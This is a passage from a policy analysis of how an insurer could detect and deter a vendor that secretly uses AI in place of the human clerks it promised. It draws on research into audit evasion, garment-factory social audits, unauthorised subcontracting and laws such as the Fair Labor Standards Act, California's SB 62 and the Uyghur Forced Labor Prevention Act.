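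| Audits | Chance that each one catches it | Penalty needed | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second year | 30% | $3.04 million | 5 years |
| Yearly | 30% | $1.52 million | 2.5 years |
| Yearly | 80% | $570,000 | 11 months |
| Quarterly | 30% | $380,000 | 8 months |
| Quarterly | 80% | $142,500 | 3 months |

The quarterly figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of catching substitution. If the manager runs the chatbot from home and the auditors search only the office, the fourth audit will fail for the same reason as the first. Frequent audits are also expensive. At $15,000 each, four a year would add 10% to the cost of a $600,000 contract.

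Losing the contract is a weak penalty by itself. A vendor that uses AI until yearly audits catch it will last 3.3 years on average and make about $1.9 million. An honest vendor with a margin of $10,000 a month would need sixteen years to earn that much.

A clawback of every fee since the substitution began would average about $2 million, which is large enough to deter substitution. But the insurer would have to prove when the substitution began, and the vendor would need to have the money. If the insurer can never collect more than $50,000, it would need monthly audits that each have at least a 76% chance of catching the substitution, because the vendor saves $38,000 between audits.

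### When more auditing produces more hiding

The calculation above treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a vendor can spend money to lower it. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor, 2016) models a supplier that chooses both how much care to take to prevent harm, such as a factory fire, and how much effort to put into hiding problems from the auditor. More auditing makes both worthwhile. But a supplier that is good at hiding problems gains less from taking care, because it will probably pass the audit anyway. If hiding increases enough, the supplier takes less care than before.

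A simplified version of the model shows when this happens. Let e be the chance that the supplier complies, h the chance that it successfully hides a violation, and a the chance that an audit would find a violation nobody had hidden. The supplier then fails the audit with probability a(1 − e)(1 − h). If k(h) is the cost of hiding, an increase in auditing reduces compliance when:

k′(h) > (1 − h) × k″(h)

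The left side is the marginal cost of hiding, and k″ measures how fast it rises. Hiding becomes the more attractive response to an extra audit when this marginal cost rises slowly or when h is already high. For example, if the total cost of hiding is proportional to h², the condition reduces to h > ½, so more auditing backfires once hiding works more than half the time. More auditing also backfires in the full model if the supplier is likely to hide successfully.

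This condition could easily hold for AI. A vendor only has to conceal an account on a website and the hours its staff didn't work, which is easier than hiding blocked exits or waste pipes from someone walking around a factory. Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common among suppliers, and none of it concerns AI.

The same logic can undermine a penalty that looks large enough. Suppose the penalty is $1 million, and the vendor can spend $250,000 a year on convincing false records that cut the chance of detection by three-quarters. If an audit catches a vendor without such records 30% of the time, the expected penalty is $300,000. The records would reduce that by $225,000, which is less than they cost, so the vendor doesn't buy them and uses AI openly within its office.

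If the insurer doubles its auditing, the chance of catching an unprepared vendor rises to 60%. False records would then cut the vendor's expected penalty by $450,000, so it buys them. Its total expected cost is $400,000, still less than the $456,000 it saves by using AI. The insurer now has only a 15% chance of catching the vendor, half of what it had before doubling its audits. If the insurer instead raised the penalty to $1.6 million, slightly above the $1.52 million calculated earlier, the vendor would still save money by using AI and buying the false records. Only a penalty above about $2.7 million would deter it.

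Plambeck and Taylor also find that when auditing backfires, a buyer can get a supplier to take more care by reducing its profit margin. One explanation is that the supplier has less reason to deceive the buyer to keep a less profitable contract. This approach seems dangerous for enforcing AI restrictions, because a price cut would drive out honest vendors first.

A supplier can also pass an inspection by doing the work somewhere else. Plambeck and Taylor (2015, working-paper version) point out that even if a buyer makes sure a supplier's own site complies, the supplier may send orders to unauthorised subcontractors. The equivalent for AI would be an office where clerks read files while a technician in another building produces most of the summaries with AI.

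Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, model a problem that arises at a random time and that only the supplier knows about. In their model, the buyer's best policy is usually to audit at random times and to pay part of the cost of fixing any problem the supplier reports. The supplier's share of that cost should never exceed the cost of evading the audit, because the supplier would then choose to evade.

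Suppose a vendor discovers that one clerk used a chatbot for 500 summaries. Redoing them costs $2,000, and hiding the problem costs $500, so the insurer would have to contribute at least $1,500 to make reporting worthwhile. That is a small amount to pay to learn about a careless clerk. But the scheme wouldn't work on a manager who ordered the substitution, because the AI use is the source of the profit and the insurer would have to offer far more than the cost of redoing some summaries.

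### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audits also fail when the auditor has a reason not to find anything. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The factories chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, then roughly $480, although proper measurements cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

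The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

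Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report this. This held even when the same firms worked under both systems at once, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

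The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The state regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a funder of the study.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and higher fees achieve little if nobody checks the results.

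The clearest implication for AI use is that a buyer shouldn't rely on an audit certificate that the vendor bought. A very low audit price is also a warning sign. The insurer should choose and pay the auditor, and have a second auditor repeat some of the checks without warning. Several buyers could pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat. Their auditor could then add up a vendor's orders across all the buyers and notice if the vendor had sold the same hours twice.

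The re-checks would be harder than in Gujarat. A factory's chimney usually emits similar pollution two weeks later, so a second team can measure it again, but a chatbot that wrote last month's summaries may have left nothing to measure. The second auditor could count the payroll again and interview different clerks, but false records might mislead both auditors.

The result also depended on a regulator that wanted accurate reports and could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An insurer has weaker powers and may care less about accuracy. If it mainly wants a document showing that it supervised its supplier, a lenient auditor suits it better, and paying the auditor directly won't make the audit more accurate.

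### The cost to the workers

Access logs and screen recordings can turn an audit into constant surveillance of clerks, who are some of the lowest-paid people in the chain, even when their manager ordered the substitution. The manager would still control the records and could falsify them.

Monitoring could also harm honest clerks. The logs in the Reddy case missed images that doctors opened at client hospitals, and a similar gap could make a clerk who read every file look like a cheat. A clerk is unlikely to have a lawyer or an expert to challenge the records. Collecting the data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Radiology Group timed its radiologists and still kept using the one whose times were too short.

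The less intrusive methods are often best suited to catching a dishonest vendor. Comparing total hours with total output requires no information about individual clerks' work. Observing fifty summaries a month takes about 33 hours of clerks' time, while recording everyone would produce roughly 6,700 hours of video. Private interviews take even less time, and they let workers report other problems.

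If the insurer needs logs, it can record when a clerk opens and closes a claim file without recording keystrokes or the screen. It can keep the clerks' names separate from the logs, look them up only when the totals don't add up, and delete the data after a few months. The contract should forbid the vendor from using the logs to set pay or work quotas, because a clerk who reads carefully could otherwise lose money for being slow.

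These limits would miss some individual cheating, because one clerk using a chatbot on a phone at home hardly changes the vendor's total hours. That may be acceptable if the insurer's main concern is a manager who replaces the whole staff. The insurer can also reduce the clerk's temptation by requiring the vendor to pay by the hour, since a clerk paid by the piece earns more by using a chatbot to finish faster.

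## What happened when clothing brands relied on codes and factory audits?

For decades, clothing brands have mostly used written codes and private audits to try to control working conditions in factories they don't own, often in countries with weak government inspection. An insurer would use the same tools on a vendor that promises human work. Researchers have studied thousands of these audits and have also measured a practice that closely resembles hidden AI use, in which a factory accepts an order and passes it to another factory without the buyer's consent.

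### Codes, auditors and who pays them

A supplier code of conduct sets out the standards a brand expects its suppliers to meet, usually on pay, hours, safety and child labour. To check compliance, brands rely on social audits, private inspections of working conditions. An auditor typically spends a few days at most in the factory and then reports to whoever paid for the audit. Some schemes also issue certificates. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an industry estimate that social audits bring in at least $300 million a year.

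Factories often pay for their own audits. Human Rights Watch cites a study of a large supplier to 70 brands, which found that brands made the factory pay for nearly half of the audits, at a cost of $645 to $3,700 each. A factory that pays can also shop around for an auditor. The owner of one auditing firm said suppliers try to find out whether an auditor is "strict or flexible" and hint that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits.

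Having the brand pay doesn't always help. An auditor in Myanmar said that she reported more than twenty problems at a factory she inspected for a Japanese brand, and that her supervisor cut the list to nine and told her the brand wanted the factory to pass. These accounts come from anonymous interviews, and auditors who agree to talk to a human rights group may be unusually disillusioned. But larger studies also find that it matters who pays.

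### Two disasters in audited factories

On 11 September 2012, about 260 workers died in a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. Several windows were barred, the emergency exits were locked, and only one exit was clear, according to *Pakistan* (2019), a case report by ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation that has supported the victims. The German discount chain KiK said it had bought 70% of the factory's output in 2011.

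About three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. The factory's owners had hired RINA, a company in Genoa, Italy, to certify it. RINA issued the certificate based on an audit by a local subcontractor in Karachi, ECCHR reports.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. That is possible for the exits, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again the next day. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that some consultants help factories do this. But if RINA is right, the conditions its auditors approved lasted two months at most, and a buyer could not have learned of the change from the certificate.

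The cause of the fire is unsettled. Pakistani courts had sentenced two men to death for arson, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The News' *Baldia Town tragedy*. Nukta's *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death* reports that the court ruled the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. The locked exits would have trapped people however the fire began.

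In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories a few months earlier. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* says the audit report described the construction quality as good. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* points out that a German government office handling a complaint found the audit had not covered the building's structure.

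Both statements can be true, which shows how a buyer can misread an audit. A brand might see the word "good" and assume that an engineer had checked the building. An insurer could likewise misread a vendor's data security certificate, which may prove that the vendor protects claim files but not that people, rather than AI, read them.

### What large samples of audits show

Researchers at Cornell University, led by Sarosh Kuruvilla, examined 40,458 factory audits from 13 countries. About 45% relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information, according to the team's summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, and that implies a share of at most about 27% in the other countries combined.

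The unreliable audits also showed shorter working weeks and much higher compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did. A vendor that secretly uses AI would instead need to invent hours in its records that nobody worked. The consultants who prepare false timesheets for clothing factories could presumably do that too.

Workers often help deceive auditors. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes investigations by the labour rights group Transparentem at nearly 20 factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. A 14-year-old at an Indian mill said that managers locked her in a room with other teenagers until the auditors left. Other workers said they lied to auditors because they feared that brands would cancel orders and they would lose their jobs. Several of the companies denied deceiving auditors.

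*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines how much difference a better auditor makes. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The study compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't explain the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

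| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Men and women on the team, instead of only men | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

These effects are small compared with those in the Gujarat pollution experiment, where a package of reforms cut false reports by 80%. One reason may be that Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors reported. If every type of auditor missed the same well-hidden problems, those problems would not appear in the comparison.

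A factory that keeps a second set of books can have it ready every day, which may explain the weak result for unannounced visits, even though they leave little time to coach workers and clean up. A vendor with a false payroll would be equally prepared.

Short and colleagues also found that a factory's fourth audit reported 2.8 fewer violations than its first. The factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them, and a buyer would have the same difficulty interpreting a vendor's improving audit results.

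Asking workers directly, away from management, can reveal far more abuse than factory audits do. In a survey of workers in Bangladesh by the auditing company ELEVATE, 30% said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. ELEVATE's audits in the same period reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18%, according to Human Rights Watch. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. In 2020, only 10% of 250 fashion brands reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

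### Orders that went to unauthorised factories

Auditing a supplier's factory doesn't help if the work is done somewhere else. Some brands whose clothes were made at Rana Plaza said they had never placed orders there. Unauthorised subcontracting, in which a supplier passes an order to a third party without the buyer's consent, is probably the closest parallel to AI substitution. In both cases the supplier wins the work based on one production process, uses another, and delivers a product that may look the same.

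Data on unauthorized subcontracting are rare because suppliers normally have reason to hide it. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, uses data from an intermediary in Asia that places brands' orders with factories. The intermediary kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection and sent its own staff to check the quality of every order during production. Suppliers that had passed an order on to another factory told the inspector where to find the clothes.

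After Rana Plaza, one division of the intermediary began recording each time a supplier told inspectors that it was using an unauthorised factory. The division didn't tell suppliers about the records or penalise anyone. The suppliers carried on as before and kept telling the inspectors the truth. The intermediary's staff had therefore been hearing about unauthorised factories all along, and the brands could have learned of them if someone had written down the answers and passed them on.

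The records cover 32,477 orders delivered between October 2013 and May 2014 by 226 factories to 30 buyers, mostly lesser-known North American brands. The factories subcontracted 36.4% of the orders without authorisation. Of the factories, 128 never did this, 72 did it with some orders, and 26 did it with every order.

*Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), an article for managers by Caro and colleagues, advises buyers to drop the worst offenders first. The industry calls some of these "mock factories" because they pass audits but make nothing. But the 26 factories that always subcontracted handled only 6.4% of all orders, less than a fifth of the unauthorised total. The other unauthorised orders came from the 72 factories that sometimes subcontracted, where an auditor would have found workers making clothes.

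Suppliers in China, Vietnam and Cambodia subcontracted about half of their orders without authorisation, while suppliers in Bangladesh did so with only 0.15%. The data come from the year after Rana Plaza, when Bangladeshi factories were under intense scrutiny, so they may have stopped either subcontracting or admitting to it.

### What predicted it

To find out what made an order more likely to go elsewhere, Caro and colleagues used a simple linear model:

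chance of subcontracting = α × (previous order) + β × (features of this order) + factory's usual level

The "previous order" term is 1 if the factory subcontracted its last order without authorisation and 0 otherwise. The features include price, delivery time and whether the buyer is a well-known brand. The last term accounts for some factories subcontracting far more than others.

The previous order had the largest effect. If a factory had subcontracted it, the chance that it would subcontract the next one rose by about 31 percentage points, an 87% increase over the average of 36.4%. The most likely explanation is that a factory with too much work subcontracts several orders in a row, though it may also be deciding on similar orders as a batch.

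Price mattered less. When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that type of clothing, the chance that the factory diverted the order rose by 3.3 percentage points, or 9%. Orders for well-known brands were about 8 points, or 22%, less likely to be diverted, perhaps because those brands check more carefully or suppliers fear the publicity, but they made up only 2.2% of orders. Orders with long deadlines were more likely to be diverted than rush orders, probably because they tend to be for plain clothes that any workshop can sew.

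Caro and colleagues then tested whether a buyer could have predicted which orders would be subcontracted. They fitted the model to the earlier orders and used it to predict the later ones. Using each factory's history and the details of the order, the model was right more than 82% of the time. Assuming that no factory would subcontract would have been right for 48% to 62% of orders, depending on the period.

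The model's accuracy depended mostly on the factory's history. Without it, the model was right for only 51% to 67% of orders and missed at least two-thirds of the subcontracted ones. A buyer that knew only the price, the deadline and the type of clothing could have told very little about whether an order would be subcontracted.

### Would the same clues reveal hidden AI use?

Caro and colleagues did not study AI, and nobody seems to have collected similar records from vendors that use it secretly. Applying their results to the insurer's vendor is therefore speculative, though some of the clues seem likely to carry over better than others.

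A vendor's past conduct should be at least as informative as a factory's. A clothing factory has to find a workshop and move cloth each time it subcontracts, but a vendor that has set up a chatbot for one batch of summaries can use it for the next with almost no extra effort. It also has little reason to go back to paying clerks. Vendors are therefore probably even more likely than factories to break the rule either never or nearly always.

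Workload may also be a useful clue. If a vendor with 42 clerks accepts twice its usual order without hiring anyone, it has more work than its staff can do, like an overbooked factory, but secretly using AI is much easier than secretly subcontracting. The insurer can see its own orders, but not those of the vendor's other customers.

Price is probably a weaker clue, because the vendor in the earlier example gains most by switching to AI and still charging $5 a summary, which leaves no sign of the switch in the price. The protection that famous brands have may not carry over either. A clothing factory usually knows whose label it is sewing in, but a vendor two contracts away may not know which insurer will read its summaries.

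The share of the model's flags that are correct also depends on how common violations are. In one test, about 43% of orders were subcontracted. The model caught 87% of those and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, so roughly four in five flags were correct. If vendors secretly used AI on only 5% of jobs, about four in five flags from a model with the same error rates would be wrong. Like an AI detector's flags, these would justify a closer look but not punishment.

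A bigger obstacle is getting the history. The clothing suppliers had a reason to be truthful, because the inspector had to find the clothes, and they lost nothing by it. An insurer could offer its vendors an amnesty and ask which jobs they had done with AI. But a vendor that admitted spending 20 cents on a summary it sold for $5 would be inviting a price cut, even if the insurer kept its promise not to penalise it. Caro and colleagues also warn that suppliers might start hiding information once buyers use such a model to decide where to place orders, which would make the records less accurate.

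Unauthorised subcontracting also leaves more evidence than secret AI use. Shirts are sewn in a building with machines and deliveries, and an inspector who learns the address can go there. At Rana Plaza, clothes in the rubble linked brands to the building. When a vendor secretly uses a chatbot, the insurer has no such site to visit, and the finished summary carries no label linking it to the chatbot.

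The two cases also differ in who could testify. When a factory sends an order to a workshop, the workshop's workers also know what happened. A vendor that switches to AI needs fewer workers, and those it dismisses may be gone before an auditor arrives. An auditor in Indonesia told Human Rights Watch about a similar problem. He had heard that factories were ending pregnant women's contracts, but he couldn't confirm it because the women had already left, and it never appeared in his findings.

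Former clerks could be better witnesses than current ones because they no longer have a job to protect by lying, but the insurer would need a way to reach them. It could require the vendor to report large staff cuts promptly, and could give every clerk a direct contact at the insurer when they start work. That would cost little, but the clerks would need to know what the vendor had promised the insurer, and some would still keep quiet in the hope of being rehired.

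## What happened when the law made buyers answer for their suppliers?

Clothing brands rarely lost anything when their private audits missed a violation. Four legal tools have changed that by putting the brands' own goods or money at stake. They worked best where inspectors could check payrolls or buildings directly. A law that made an insurer answer for its vendor's hidden AI use would give the insurer similar reasons to check, but the law's enforcers would have much less to inspect.

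### Blocking the goods

The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets a minimum wage and overtime pay, and bans shipping goods across state lines if the employer underpaid the workers who made them. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #80* (2014) explains how officials block these "hot goods". Investigators check the payroll and question workers. If they find violations, they ask the employer to hold the goods back. If the employer refuses, the department can ask a federal court for an order to stop the shipment. The order can bind anyone holding the goods, including a brand that owes the workers nothing. The brand can free its goods by paying the missing wages.

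Officials made little use of this power against clothing firms until the 1990s, when many retailers began restocking every week and a manufacturer could lose its order over a short delay. Ordinary penalties were too small to deter underpayment. Weil estimates in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* that a sewing contractor with 35 workers underpaid them by about $11,850 a year. The contractor had roughly an 8% chance of being investigated each year, and a typical fine was $1,086. Even if it also had to repay the year's underpayment, its expected cost was only about $1,000.

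The department therefore pressured the manufacturers that ordered the sewing. It released blocked goods only if the manufacturer made sure the workers got their back pay and agreed to monitor its contractors. To measure the effect, government investigators inspected randomly chosen contractors in the garment districts of two cities and counted minimum wage violations per 100 workers.

| Survey | No monitoring | Any monitoring | Payroll review and unannounced visits |
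|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California, 1998 | 52 | 27 | 22 |
| Southern California, 2000 | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| New York, 1999 | 31 | 17 | 3 |
| New York, 2001 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Some of these differences arose because monitored contractors were a different kind of firm. After adjusting for size, product and other features, Weil found that combining payroll review with unannounced visits was associated with about 29 fewer violations per 100 workers in Southern California in 2000. Weaker monitoring had no statistically significant effect. Manufacturers may also have picked contractors that already obeyed the law, and among established contractors the monitoring made no measurable difference. But among contractors less than two years old, which had no track record for manufacturers to judge, it was associated with about 22 fewer violations. The samples were small, with 62 to 79 contractors each.

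These results are much better than those of the private factory audits described earlier, where unannounced visits barely changed the number of reported violations. One reason may be that the manufacturers stood to lose a shipment. Another is that government investigators counted the violations here, so a lenient auditor couldn't make a contractor look good.

A federal survey of Southern California in 2022 still found violations at more than 50 garment firms and pay as low as $1.58 an hour, according to texfash's *Just $1.58/hr*. The threat of liability can still get an individual brand to act, though. HeySoCal's *Labor Department recovers $1.1M for 165 LA garment workers* reports that the clothing brand Beyond Yoga paid $582,317 in back wages that its contractors owed, plus the same amount in damages, and agreed to monitor those contractors.

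The main criticism is that blocking goods can force a company to settle before anyone has tested the evidence. In 2012 the department accused two Oregon blueberry growers of keeping pickers off the books and blocked their fruit, and the growers settled. According to the National Agricultural Law Center (2014), a federal magistrate later called blocking millions of dollars of perishable goods "unlawfully coercive", and a judge upheld the ruling. Tidgren reports in *Federal Magistrate Judge Recommends Vacating Judgments* that the department agreed in early 2015 to return the money.

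In the simplest equivalent for AI, the insurer would withhold payment until the vendor shows that people read the files. This has a worse version of the blueberry problem. Like a holdback, it would hurt honest vendors most, because they need the money to pay their clerks.

In a closer equivalent, a regulator could forbid the insurer to rely on any claim decision based on an unread file until a person had read that file. Reading a month's 10,000 files would take about 6,700 hours, which gives the insurer a strong reason to check the vendor beforehand. The regulator wouldn't need customs checks, because the decision takes effect at home even though the summary may come from abroad. This wouldn't work for something like advertising copy, which has already had its effect by the time anyone investigates.

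It would also need a new law, because the existing one concerns wages and working hours and fits electronic work badly. In 1945 the Supreme Court held in *Western Union v. Lenroot* that a telegraph company did not "ship" telegrams under the Act's child labour clause.

Lawmakers would have to be careful about copying the Act's good-faith exception, which protects a purchaser that relied on the producer's written assurance. If an AI law had the same exception, the insurer could protect itself by filing the vendor's attestation and asking nothing further. But two of the exception's limits would suit an AI law well. The exception doesn't cover a manufacturer that owned the goods during the violation, and an insurer that sends out its own claim files is in much the same position as a manufacturer that sends out its own cloth. The exception also may not protect a purchaser that knows its supplier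 has sold hot goods before and does nothing about it.

### Making the brand pay the wages

Under California's Garment Worker Protection Act, or SB 62, a brand can owe its contractors' workers money even if nobody blocks its goods. The law passed in 2021. Since January 2022, it has banned piece rates in garment manufacturing and made brands jointly liable for wages their contractors fail to pay, according to the Daily Journal's *California fashion compliance enters a new era*. A worker can claim the full amount from any company in the chain. The earlier law limited each company's liability to its proportionate share, the California Globe reports, so a worker whose employer had gone bankrupt could lose part of the money.

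Fashion Law Journal's *California SB 62 and the Garment Worker Protection Act Breakdown* explains that a label sewn into the garment can create a rebuttable presumption that the brand is liable. The brand then has to prove that it doesn't owe the money, so the worker doesn't have to trace the chain of contracts. The state's Labor Commissioner must decide within 90 to 120 days.

There seem to be no public totals of claims or recoveries under SB 62, so it is hard to tell how much workers have gained. The 2022 federal survey shows that serious underpayment continued in the law's first year, but that was too early for a fair test. One weakness is that workers can enforce joint liability only through the Labor Commissioner's office. The California State Auditor recommended that the legislature make the office report every year on its backlog of claims and its vacant posts, but the legislature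 took no action. A brand can also pay for the same work twice, even if it checked the contractor carefully. The law lets it reclaim the money from the contractor, but that helps little if the contractor has closed.

For AI, joint liability would make the insurer liable for a vendor's hidden AI use whether or not it knew. Of the four devices, this one deals best with a buyer that would rather not know. Suppose the insurer can pay $5 a summary to a vendor it trusts or $3 to one it suspects of using AI. On 10,000 summaries a month, the cheaper vendor saves it $240,000 a year. If the law punishes only insurers that knew about the AI, the insurer can take the lower price and avoid asking whether the vendor uses it. If the insurer is liable either way and has a 10% chance each year of getting caught, any penalty above $2.4 million would, on average, cost it more than it saves.

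Joint liability doesn't depend on a border either, since the regulator has jurisdiction over the insurer. But it can't produce evidence. An underpaid garment worker knows about the underpayment, has a reason to complain and can cut out a label to show which company the clothes were for. A clerk whose manager switches to a chatbot may lose nothing until the dismissals start. A patient may lose more if a doctor relies on a bad summary, but the patient doesn't know that the vendor exists.

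A law could give dismissed clerks a reason to come forward by paying them a fixed share of any penalty. The clerks could then use a claim file's reference number to identify the insurer. Even if an intermediary had removed the insurer's name before sending the files on, the number would probably still match the insurer's records.

### Presuming a violation until the importer disproves it

Xinjiang, a region in western China, grows about 90% of the country's cotton. Congress found credible evidence that the Chinese authorities force Uyghurs and other minorities there to work. Auditors can't check this, because workers in the region can't speak freely. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, therefore presumes that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, and bars it from the United States unless the importer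 proves otherwise.

*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that US customs published in June 2026. If customs suspects a link to Xinjiang but hasn't confirmed it, it can detain the shipment. The importer then has 30 days to respond, either by showing that the supply chain has no such link or by accepting the link and proving, by "clear and convincing evidence", that nobody was forced to work. If customs has confirmed the link, it excludes the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest. Customs expects records from every tier of suppliers. Signed statements are unlikely to satisfy it, and missing records for one supplier can lead customs to deny a request for an exception.

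CBP, the customs agency, has refused more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion since the law began, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026). The UFLPA Entity List grew to 187 companies in August 2026. From October 2024 to April 2026, CBP detained 17,651 shipments and refused 10,959 of them, or 62%. In an earlier analysis, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that CBP released only about 6.5% of detained goods in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure comes from older statistics that CBP replaced in 2026, and the old and new counts don't match.

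The number of shipments also overstates recent enforcement. The value of detained goods fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to about $183 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*. The 17,651 shipments were worth an average of less than $17,000 each. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) suggests that the August additions, the first under President Trump, may signal a new wave of enforcement.

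Customs can also test the goods. Cotton absorbs elements from local water and soil, and the mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the same element) varies from place to place, so a laboratory can compare a shirt's cotton with samples of known origin. Researchers who tested 822 products in 2023 and 2024 found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19%, The Business of Fashion reports. Customs' own early tests found it in 10 of 37 garments, according to Just Style's *Isotopic testing shows ten of 37 garments contain Xinjiang cotton*. But customs doesn't clear a shipment on the basis of a test alone, and it used the method sparingly at first. Barnabi reports in *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase* that it tested 86 samples for $1.3 million, about $15,000 each. Customs has since opened three laboratories of its own.

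The law has changed what companies buy. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that imports of vinyl flooring fell by 48% in a year after customs began detaining it. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41% to 25%.

The main criticism is that much of the trade has simply moved. The largest Chinese makers of solar panels set up separate production lines for the American market. In a 2023 survey cited by CSIS, 45% of companies with a detained shipment had sent it to another country. Chinese mills also sell cotton fabric to factories in countries such as Vietnam, and Just Style's *Vietnam allegedly laundering Xinjiang cotton* describes how hard it is to detect the cotton's origin once those factories sew it into clothes. *VOC Testifies Before the Office of the United States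 Trade Representative*, from the campaign group Victims of Communism, puts Xinjiang's direct exports at $64.4 billion in 2025, up from $19.5 billion in 2021. There is little sign that forced labour in the region has declined.

For AI, the equivalent would be to presume that a chatbot wrote the summaries unless the vendor proves that people did. Signed promises wouldn't count as proof. The vendor would need payroll records that match its output, or logs from a remote desktop that the insurer runs. A vendor that hides its AI use now benefits from the lack of physical traces, but under this presumption the lack of evidence would count against it.

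Honest vendors would bear the cost too. If proof costs 50 cents a summary, an honest vendor loses half its $1 margin unless the insurer pays more. The presumption would also be much less justified than the one about Xinjiang. If 5% of vendors secretly used AI, presuming that every vendor did would be wrong 19 times out of 20. A better rule would apply only to vendors with a record of violations, or with prices too low to cover their wages. Past conduct was the best predictor of unauthorised subcontracting in the clothing study, but a small vendor can escape its record by changing its name. CSIS found that some Chinese companies had dissolved or sold businesses linked to Xinjiang, and that production sometimes continued under new owners.

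Rerouting would be less of a problem for claims work than it is for cotton. An importer can sell refused shirts in another country, but a vendor has no other buyer for a summary of an American patient's claim file. A vendor might use human clerks for insurers that demand proof and AI for everyone else, much as the solar companies separated their production lines. Splitting production this way undermines a law meant to end forced labour, but an insurer that demands proof would still get the human work it paid for, provided the vendor doesn't use the same clerks' hours as proof for several customers.

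A bigger difficulty is that no customs officer would check the vendor's proof. A customs officer has no stake in the sale, but an insurer applying the presumption itself could accept weak proof from a vendor whose price it liked. A regulator could review that proof when it inspects the insurer, though probably months later.

The European Union has chosen a milder approach to forced labour. From December 2027, its Forced Labour Regulation will ban the sale and export of products made with forced labour, but authorities will generally have to prove the violation. A separate directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU has narrowed it sharply, so that it now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and no longer includes EU-wide rules on when victims can sue. These companies have until July 2029 to comply.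 Neither law is about whether a vendor used AI.

### Inspectors that a brand can't overrule

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing brands and global unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement on factory safety. Engineers who don't work for the brand or the factory inspect each factory building and list its hazards. The factory gets a repair plan with deadlines, and inspectors return to check the work. If the factory refuses to make repairs, every brand in the agreement has to stop buying from it. Workers can complain directly to the inspectorate, and the unions can take a brand to arbitration if it breaks its promises.

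Since 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, which brands, unions and factory owners run together, has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories as of 30 June. Inspectors had found 156,325 hazards and verified that factories had corrected 81% of them. Factories said another 7% were ready for checking. Inspectors found more than 60,000 of the hazards on follow-up visits, so a single inspection would have missed many of them or taken place before they arose. IndustriALL, one of the two global unions, counts 297 brands in the wider agreement, which now includes Pakistan, and more than 1,831 resolved complaints.

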